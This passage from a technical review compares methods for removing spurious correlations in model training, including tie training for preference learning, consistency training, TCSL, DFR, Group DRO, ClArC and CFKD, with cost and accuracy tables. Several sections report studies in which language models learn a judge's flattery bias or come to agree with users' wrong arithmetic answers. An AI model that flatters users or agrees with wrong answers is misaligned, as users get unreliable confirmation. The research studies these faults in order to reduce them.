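In this model, any share of ties removes the spurious weight completely. When the correlation is only partial, the spurious feature can carry extra information about the preferred response, so the weight shrinks without disappearing. If a quarter of the data is ties, and the spurious feature's variance is five times as large in ties as in ordinary comparisons, the bound Moya and colleagues derive is 37.5% of the original weight.

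A test of tie training used a language model that chose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Features such as building age and lobby size had no effect on quality but were almost perfectly correlated with it in the training data.

| Test data | Ordinary DPO | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlation as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| No correlation | 74.0% | 82.9% |
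| Reversed correlation | 64.2% | 86.7% |

The largest gain is on the reversed data, but it may overstate how much the model's reliance on spurious features has fallen. When the spurious features are almost exactly the reverse of the core ones, a model usually chooses the better hotel as long as it gives the core features more weight than the spurious ones. When the features are uncorrelated, even a small weight on the spurious features can decide a close comparison. This would explain why the model with ties does worse on uncorrelated data than on reversed data. Its result on uncorrelated data is still nearly ten points below its result on training-like data.

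Some ties are also more useful for training than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) rank ties by the size of the margin a model gives them after ordinary DPO, since a model learns nothing from a tie whose margin is already zero. Computing the margins doesn't require knowing the spurious features. On a similar hotel task with reversed correlations, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. On a task where the safer of two training responses usually had more emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

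Tie training replaces group labels with judgements that two responses are equally good. Nobody has to name the spurious features, as long as the tied responses happen to differ in them. In the experiments, however, the researchers knew which features were spurious and used that knowledge to build the ties, for example by removing emojis from a response. They describe finding reliable ties at scale as an open problem.

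Tie training can reduce a model's reliance on flattery only to the judge's own level. Suppose a judge scores responses by quality plus a tenth of their flattery. When the judge considers two responses tied, the more flattering one is lower in quality by a tenth of the difference in flattery. A model trained to score such pairs equally ends up with θ_s = 0.1θ_c, which is the judge's own bias. Tie training therefore only partly solves the problem of overseers who are sometimes fooled.

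### Consistency training

Consistency training needs less human input than any of these methods. It trains a language model to behave consistently, for instance across different phrasings of a prompt. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven versions on models they had fine-tuned to have particular faults. In five versions, the model generates its own training labels, for example by revising its first answer. The other two compare a prompt with the same prompt plus a cue that triggers the fault. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to give the same answer to both, and activation consistency training (ACT) trains it to have similar internal activations on both.

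To test spurious correlations, Africa and Mani used restaurant reviews. In the training data, mentions of a restaurant's ambiance coincided with ratings of three or four, and the test data reversed this relation. The five label-generating methods reduced the fault in 50% of 173 runs, the rate expected by chance. BCT lowered the error rate by 13.2 points on average and ACT raised it by 9.5, but neither result was statistically significant. BCT reduced the fault in 14 of 20 runs, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

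Another experiment in the study is closer to the case without counterexamples. Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed an answer and the model confirmed it. Every proposed answer was correct, so "check the arithmetic" and "agree with the user" led to the same response. In the test problems, the user proposed wrong answers, and the experiment measured how often the model agreed with them. The label-generating methods reduced this agreement in only 25% of 174 runs and usually increased it. BCT increased it by 10.0 points on average and ACT by 18.8.

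The label-generating methods use no outside information about which behaviour is intended. BCT and ACT need someone to supply the misleading cues, but they treat the model's response to the clean prompt as correct. Africa and Mani point out that their models often agreed with wrong answers on clean prompts too, so training for consistency could reinforce the fault. In a comparison of Llama models, consistency training increased agreement with wrong answers by 19.8 points in the base versions and hardly changed it in the instruction-tuned versions.

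## Cost and accuracy compared

Methods for removing spurious correlations differ in computation as much as in the labels they need. One way to compare them is to count passes through the network. A forward pass computes the network's output for one example, and a backward pass computes the gradient, which takes about twice as long. If a forward pass costs *F*, ERM on *n* examples for *T* epochs costs

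$$T\,n\,(F+2F)=3\,T\,n\,F$$

One epoch of ERM therefore takes 3*nF* of compute, the unit used below. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* uses the same assumptions to estimate the compute needed for its own method, two-stage cumulative sample loss (TCSL), which selects a small, more balanced subset of the training set.

### Counting passes

Group DRO trains one network and updates one weight per group, so it takes *T* epochs, or at most the equivalent of 1.05*T* based on the running times Sagawa and colleagues measured. Learning from Failure trains two networks side by side, which takes the equivalent of 2*T* epochs. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) trains one network, then needs a single forward pass over the data for its new last layer. For the 1,199 Waterbirds validation images, that pass is equivalent to 8% of a training epoch. Fitting a linear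 layer to the stored features adds very little.

Adversarial training on inputs costs far more, (*K* + 1)*T* for an attack of *K* gradient steps.

An adversary that groups the training examples can need extra models as well. AGRO's grouper relies on cross-validation, and *k* full-length models, each trained on a share (*k* − 1)/*k* of the data, cost

$$k\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}\cdot T=(k-1)\,T$$

so five of them add 4*T*. AGRO itself should need less than five full-length models would suggest, because Paranjape and colleagues use weaker ERM models, trained for less time or with less capacity. Five models trained for 10 epochs instead of 100 would add 40 epochs, not 400.

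The table works out the costs for *T* = 100.

| Procedure | Cost | Epochs, one setting | Epochs, 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM or Group DRO | *T* | 100 | 2,000 |
| Last-layer retraining | Just over *T* | About 100 | About 100 |
| TCSL, selecting the data only | 1.1*T* | 110 | 2,200 |
| Two networks trained together | 2*T* | 200 | 4,000 |
| TCSL with a final network | 2.1*T* | 210 | 4,200 |
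| Five cross-validation models, then a classifier | 5*T* | 500 | 2,400 |
| Ten-step input adversary | 11*T* | 1,100 | 22,000 |

The last column assumes that a developer repeats only the work that a new setting changes. This helps last-layer retraining most, because trying 20 penalties means refitting a linear layer 20 times on the same stored features. Tuning the original network as well would bring the total back to 2,000 epochs. Cross-validation errors can also be reused, and retraining the cross-validation models for every setting would raise the total from 2,400 epochs to 10,000. An input adversary's perturbations can't be reused because they depend on the current classifier.

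A small adversary that reweights examples, as in Group DRO or adversarially reweighted learning, therefore adds little computation. Even AGRO's grouper takes little computation to update, because each step needs only a forward pass through the frozen task model, which is about a third of the work of an ordinary training step. An inner loop such as the ten attack steps, an extra full-size network, or a long search over settings takes a lot of computation. Searching 20 settings for ERM takes more than one run against a ten-step adversary. Without group labels, the search may also end with a poor choice of settings, an effect measured by the "price of unawareness".

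Epoch counts can mislead when a method changes the size of the dataset. The TCSL study lists Just Train Twice with an epoch count of 2*T*, which is too high for CelebA, where the identifier stops after one epoch. The count may be too low for Waterbirds, because the error set has roughly 257 images and each appears 100 times in the enlarged dataset. One pass therefore covers about 30,200 images, more than six times the original number.

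### Selecting a tenth of the data

TCSL looks for a subset of the training data on which ordinary training gives good worst-group accuracy:

1. Train a biased network for *T*/10 epochs. After each epoch, give every example a weight of exp(−ℓ/*m*), where ℓ is its loss and *m* is the median loss, so that the easiest examples count most.
2. Freeze the biased network and train a second network for *T* epochs, adding the logarithm of the biased network's probabilities to the second network's output.
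3. Average each example's loss over the epochs of each network. The first average scores the difficulty of its spurious feature, and the second scores the difficulty of its core feature.
4. Split the examples into two clusters by their losses under the biased network, and select from the high-loss cluster first.
5. Fill any remaining places from the other cluster. For small subsets, spread the choice evenly over 50 levels of core-feature difficulty. For larger ones, take the easiest examples.
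6. Train an ordinary class-balanced network on the selected examples.

In step 1, an example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with four times that loss gets 0.02. Step 2 uses logit correction. Suppose the biased network gives "waterbird" a 95% probability whenever there is water. The added logarithms then favour "waterbird" by log(0.95/0.05) = 2.9, and that alone gives the right answer for a waterbird on water. The second network has to favour "landbird" by more than 2.9 to classify a landbird on water correctly, which it can do reliably only by using the bird.

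The figure of 1.1*T* covers steps 1 to 5 but omits the biased network's predictions in step 2. Computing them once and storing them would take a third of an epoch. If training randomly crops or flips the images, the biased network has to process each new version, which raises the total to about 1.4*T*. The losses need little memory, because they amount to 31 numbers per image for a 300-epoch run, while the image itself has about 150,000.

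In the main experiments, the final network trains on only the selected tenth of the images, but for ten times as many epochs, so it makes as many updates as ERM on all the data. This brings the total to 2.1*T*, slightly more than training two full networks.

With 10% of the data, worst-group accuracy rose from 81.2% to 91.9% on Waterbirds. It rose from 66.0% to 84.3% on UrbanCars-B, where the background is the only spurious feature, and from 73.2% to 79.4% on MetaShift, which shows cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. Using logit correction for the final model on MetaShift gave 76.2%. This 3.2-point difference is not much larger than the spread of about two points for each method over three runs.

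TCSL uses no group labels, but the user has to decide how much data to keep. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 91.9% with 10% of the data, 88.6% with 40% and 83.7% with 80%. On UrbanCars-B, it was 84.3%, 81.9% and 73.9%. Keeping 10% suits these two datasets because 5% of their images are counterexamples, so a subset that included all of them would be half counterexamples. Using true group labels to select every counterexample, then filling the rest of the subset at random, gave 92.7% on Waterbirds and 84.0% on UrbanCars-B, about the same as TCSL with 10% of the data.

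A developer who didn't know the share of counterexamples could try several subset sizes. Computing the scores once and training on five subsets would take 6.1*T* epochs, or 610 at *T* = 100. The developer would then need a way to choose among the five models without group labels.

### Measured times and what they exclude

The shortest reported times cover only the last stage of a method. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li and colleagues report the time to learn their feature transformation and new last layer on an Nvidia 3090 graphics card. Kirichenko and colleagues report that retraining the last layer of ImageNet models takes minutes on a single graphics processor. The TCSL times come from an Nvidia A100.

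| What the researchers timed | Time | What the time excludes |
|---|---|---|
| *Let Samples Speak*, Waterbirds | 2 seconds | ERM training and computing the features |
| *Let Samples Speak*, CelebA | 3 seconds | The same |
| *Let Samples Speak*, MultiNLI | 16 seconds | The same |
| DFR on ImageNet models | Minutes | Training the original network |
| TCSL, one epoch on Waterbirds | 6.6 seconds | All other epochs |
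| TCSL, selecting the Waterbirds subset | 1.2 seconds | Training both networks and the final one |

On Waterbirds, the 330 epochs for TCSL's two scoring networks take about 36 minutes at 6.6 seconds each. The study's 300-epoch final run would take another 33 minutes at the same speed. If the ERM run before *Let Samples Speak* also took 33 minutes, the 2 seconds reported for the method itself would be about 0.1% of the total. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different hardware.

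A few seconds may still be the right figure for someone who already has a trained network. Li and colleagues report that on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, their method raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2% but lowered average accuracy from 89.8% to 81.9%. Group DRO, which needs group labels, reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.5%.

### A test with very few counterexamples

Most benchmark results come from datasets with far more minority examples than a small hospital could collect. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, from April 2026, compares five repair methods when such examples are scarce. It uses five image tasks:

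- In Squares, a synthetic dataset, the brightness of a small square determines the class, and the brightness of the background is spurious.
- In a CelebA task, the model detects smiles, and the opacity of an added watermark is spurious.
- In a second CelebA task, the model detects blond hair, and gender is spurious.
- In Camelyon17, the model detects cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, whose images differ in colour.
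- In Follicles, the model judges the maturity of ovarian follicles, and their size is spurious.

For every task except Follicles, the researchers drew two versions of the dataset, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the first version, the spurious feature matched the class in 98% of the images in each class. In the second, the feature was evenly split in one class and had the same value in 98% of the images in the other class. The smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images. For Follicles, the researchers kept the natural correlation and used all 1,507 images.

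The study trained a randomly initialised ResNet-18 on each version, then applied every repair method to the trained network. It used Group DRO to fine-tune that network rather than to train one from scratch. DFR had to reuse training images because it had no extra data.

Two of the methods belong to a family called class artifact compensation (ClArC). Both compare images of one class with and without the spurious feature to estimate its direction *v* in the network's internal features. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) moves every feature vector *a* to the same position along that direction:

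$$h(a)=(I-vv^\top)\,a+vv^\top z$$

Here *z* is the average for images without the spurious feature. Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) instead fine-tunes the network with a penalty on how strongly its output *f* responds to that direction:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}+\lambda\big(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The fifth method is Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which generates altered images and has a teacher judge them. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four groups, with worst-group accuracy in brackets. All methods except CFKD used true group labels.

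| Task and skewed classes | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, both | 51.1 (1.8) | 52.1 (4.8) | 61.3 (50.3) | 78.6 (37.3) | 79.6 (53.6) | 94.5 (88.3) |
| Squares, one | 68.1 (12.0) | 73.9 (50.0) | 77.1 (58.8) | 85.2 (63.0) | 92.4 (81.0) | 91.5 (78.0) |
| Smiling, both | 51.3 (7.3) | 57.5 (34.1) | 56.3 (4.8) | 65.9 (27.6) | 68.7 (32.6) | 79.6 (51.2) |
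| Smiling, one | 59.4 (1.0) | 58.2 (1.5) | 64.0 (42.7) | 65.6 (14.3) | 80.5 (65.4) | 86.6 (84.4) |
| Blond, both | 72.7 (38.2) | 73.1 (35.8) | 73.0 (39.4) | 74.4 (38.8) | 74.5 (55.8) | 79.1 (52.1) |
| Blond, one | 76.2 (40.6) | 76.9 (41.8) | 77.2 (43.0) | 77.1 (55.8) | 78.6 (66.1) | 87.2 (67.9) |
| Camelyon17, both | 55.3 (9.2) | 63.2 (23.0) | 72.6 (53.9) | 72.1 (62.6) | 81.3 (68.7) | 78.7 (45.9) |
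| Camelyon17, one | 75.4 (42.1) | 81.8 (60.5) | 81.0 (75.6) | 81.5 (65.3) | 75.1 (54.9) | 75.4 (36.2) |
| Follicles | 72.5 (48.1) | 82.7 (70.8) | 79.2 (66.7) | 76.6 (66.7) | 79.8 (66.7) | 83.9 (66.7) |
| Mean | 64.7 (22.3) | 68.8 (35.8) | 71.3 (48.4) | 75.2 (47.9) | 78.9 (60.5) | 84.1 (63.4) |

CFKD has the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine tests. Its lead in worst-group accuracy is much smaller, averaging 2.9 points over RR-ClArC, and it ranks first by that measure on only four tests. On the second Camelyon17 test, it leaves average group accuracy unchanged and lowers worst-group accuracy.

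The researchers also replaced the true group labels with labels from spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy makes a heatmap showing which parts of each image contributed to the prediction, then arranges the images so that those with similar heatmaps lie close together. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers, who knew which spurious feature they were looking for, outlined most clusters by eye.

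SpRAy labelled Squares almost perfectly. On the first Smiling test, it put 30 images in a minority group that should have had 10, and only 6 of the 30 belonged there. It found no usable groups for the blond-hair task, where it separated images by background colour instead of gender. On one version of Camelyon17, it picked out images with a black bar across them. Background colour and the black bar may be real shortcuts in the small samples, but no labels exist to check this. The next table averages the five tests for which SpRAy gave usable labels.

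| Method | True group labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 69.6 (44.0) | 65.7 (38.6) |
| Group DRO | 71.0 (51.2) | 70.2 (48.7) |
| P-ClArC | 77.6 (52.0) | 74.3 (41.1) |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1 (57.8) | 75.8 (48.4) |

CFKD averages 85.0 (64.1) on the same five tests. The losses from SpRAy labels look moderate partly because the averages exclude the tests on which SpRAy failed.

Choosing settings was unreliable even with true labels. With two validation images in a minority group, one image changes that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over groups by 12.5. A network that gets 60% of a minority group right will classify both images correctly 36% of the time, scoring the same as a perfect network on that group. With SpRAy labels on Follicles, choosing an RR-ClArC model by validation score was little better than choosing at random.

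Including search time also changes which methods are fast. P-ClArC took one or two minutes per setting and never more than 25 epochs, but the researchers searched over 13 positions in the network, two classes and two ways of estimating the direction. Testing all 52 combinations would take 52 to 104 minutes, while the longest single Group DRO runs took under two hours. DFR usually converged within a few epochs, while Group DRO often needed several hundred. RR-ClArC needed more than 200 in some cases, and each epoch took 10% to 100% longer than in ordinary training.

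### Why Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation did best

CFKD had more information than the other methods. Its teacher was again an oracle trained on data with equal groups, so the teacher had learned from many more counterexamples than the eight per group available to the other methods. The results therefore apply to a developer who has an equally reliable teacher and can get four generated images judged for each original, or about 4,000 for a set of 1,000.

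CFKD also had more data to train on. DFR and CFKD both refitted only the last layer of the same network, but on the first Squares test DFR reached a group average of 52.1% and CFKD reached 94.5%. The study suggests that DFR did badly on Squares because refitting the last layer may not be enough when the features are simple. CFKD's result counts against that explanation, since refitting the last layer was enough with suitable data.

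DFR was at a disadvantage on most tests because it had 32 images, and the original network usually classified all of them correctly. The loss was therefore close to zero, and refitting hardly changed the weights. On Follicles, DFR had 372 images, and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly. DFR came within 1.2 points of CFKD on average group accuracy there and beat it by 4.1 points on worst-group accuracy. Group DRO had a similar disadvantage because it also started from a network that had fitted most of its training data.

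CFKD also avoided relying on the tiny validation groups of two images each, because its stopping point depended on the teacher's feedback. This feedback took a lot of computation, since CFKD has to train a diffusion model and then generate the images. The researchers describe CFKD as the most demanding method they tested, and they ran only one round to limit the computation.

The study is not an independent evaluation of CFKD, because Sidney Bender developed the method and his co-author, Ole Delzer, co-wrote the 2025 paper on it with him. They disclose the handicap for DFR and provide their code, so others can repeat the tests with held-out data for DFR and with Group DRO trained from scratch.

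### Labels, cost and accuracy side by side

The table below combines results from three studies. The UrbanCars-B results come from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, and the scarce-data results are means over nine tests in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. The third set, from Paranjape and colleagues, averages accuracy on the main known worst group in each of four benchmarks. Accuracies are comparable only within a test. The table omits *Let Samples Speak* because its scores for rival methods on the standard benchmarks match those in the original papers, so they don't come from a common experiment.

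| Test | Method | Group labels for training? | Group labels for choosing settings? | Cost of one setting | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars-B | Class-balanced ERM | No | No | *T* | 66.0% |
| UrbanCars-B | Group DRO | Yes | Yes | *T* | 71.3% |
| UrbanCars-B | Group-balanced ERM | Yes | Yes | *T* | 74.5% |
| UrbanCars-B | DFR | Only for the last layer | Yes | Just over *T* | 77.5% |
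| UrbanCars-B | Logit correction | No | Yes | 2*T* | 78.7% |
| UrbanCars-B | TCSL | No | No | 2.1*T* | 84.3% |
| Scarce data | ERM | No | No | *T* | 22.3% |
| Scarce data | DFR | Only for the last layer | Yes | *T* and a few short epochs | 35.8% |
| Scarce data | P-ClArC | Yes | Yes | *T* and up to 25 epochs | 47.9% |
| Scarce data | Group DRO | Yes | Yes | *T* and often several hundred epochs | 48.4% |
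| Scarce data | RR-ClArC | Yes | Yes | *T* and sometimes over 200 epochs | 60.5% |
| Scarce data | CFKD | No, but needs a teacher | No, but needs a teacher | *T*, a diffusion model and four generated images per example | 63.4% |
| AGRO's benchmarks | ERM | No | No | *T* | 66.0% |
| AGRO's benchmarks | Just Train Twice | No | No | About 2*T* | 68.0% |
| AGRO's benchmarks | AGRO | No | For one setting | *T*, cross-validation models and a grouper | 79.9% |
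| AGRO's benchmarks | Group DRO | Yes | Yes | *T* | 85.1% |

Methods that use more computation are more accurate in parts of this table, but labels and data often explain the difference better. Group DRO is the best method on AGRO's benchmarks and one of the least computationally intensive, because it has the true group labels. DFR beats Group DRO by 6.2 points on UrbanCars-B but trails it by 12.6 on the scarce data, where DFR had only eight images per group on most tests.

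Those two comparisons are the closest these studies come to a fair test of an adversarial method against one that needs less compute, and both use a tiny adversary that is given the groups. None of the three studies runs a learned adversary and last-layer retraining on the same network with the same data and search budget. Paranjape and colleagues do not compare AGRO with last-layer retraining. The scarce-data study has no adversary that works without group labels. The TCSL study quotes a Waterbirds score for EIIL from other work, but its own runs on UrbanCars-B and MetaShift include no learned adversary. None of the three studies includes adversarial training on inputs.

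A fair test would fix the total computation, including the search. At *T* = 100, a budget of 1,100 epochs is enough to train either one classifier against a ten-step adversary or almost eleven ordinary networks, with the last layer of each refitted many times.
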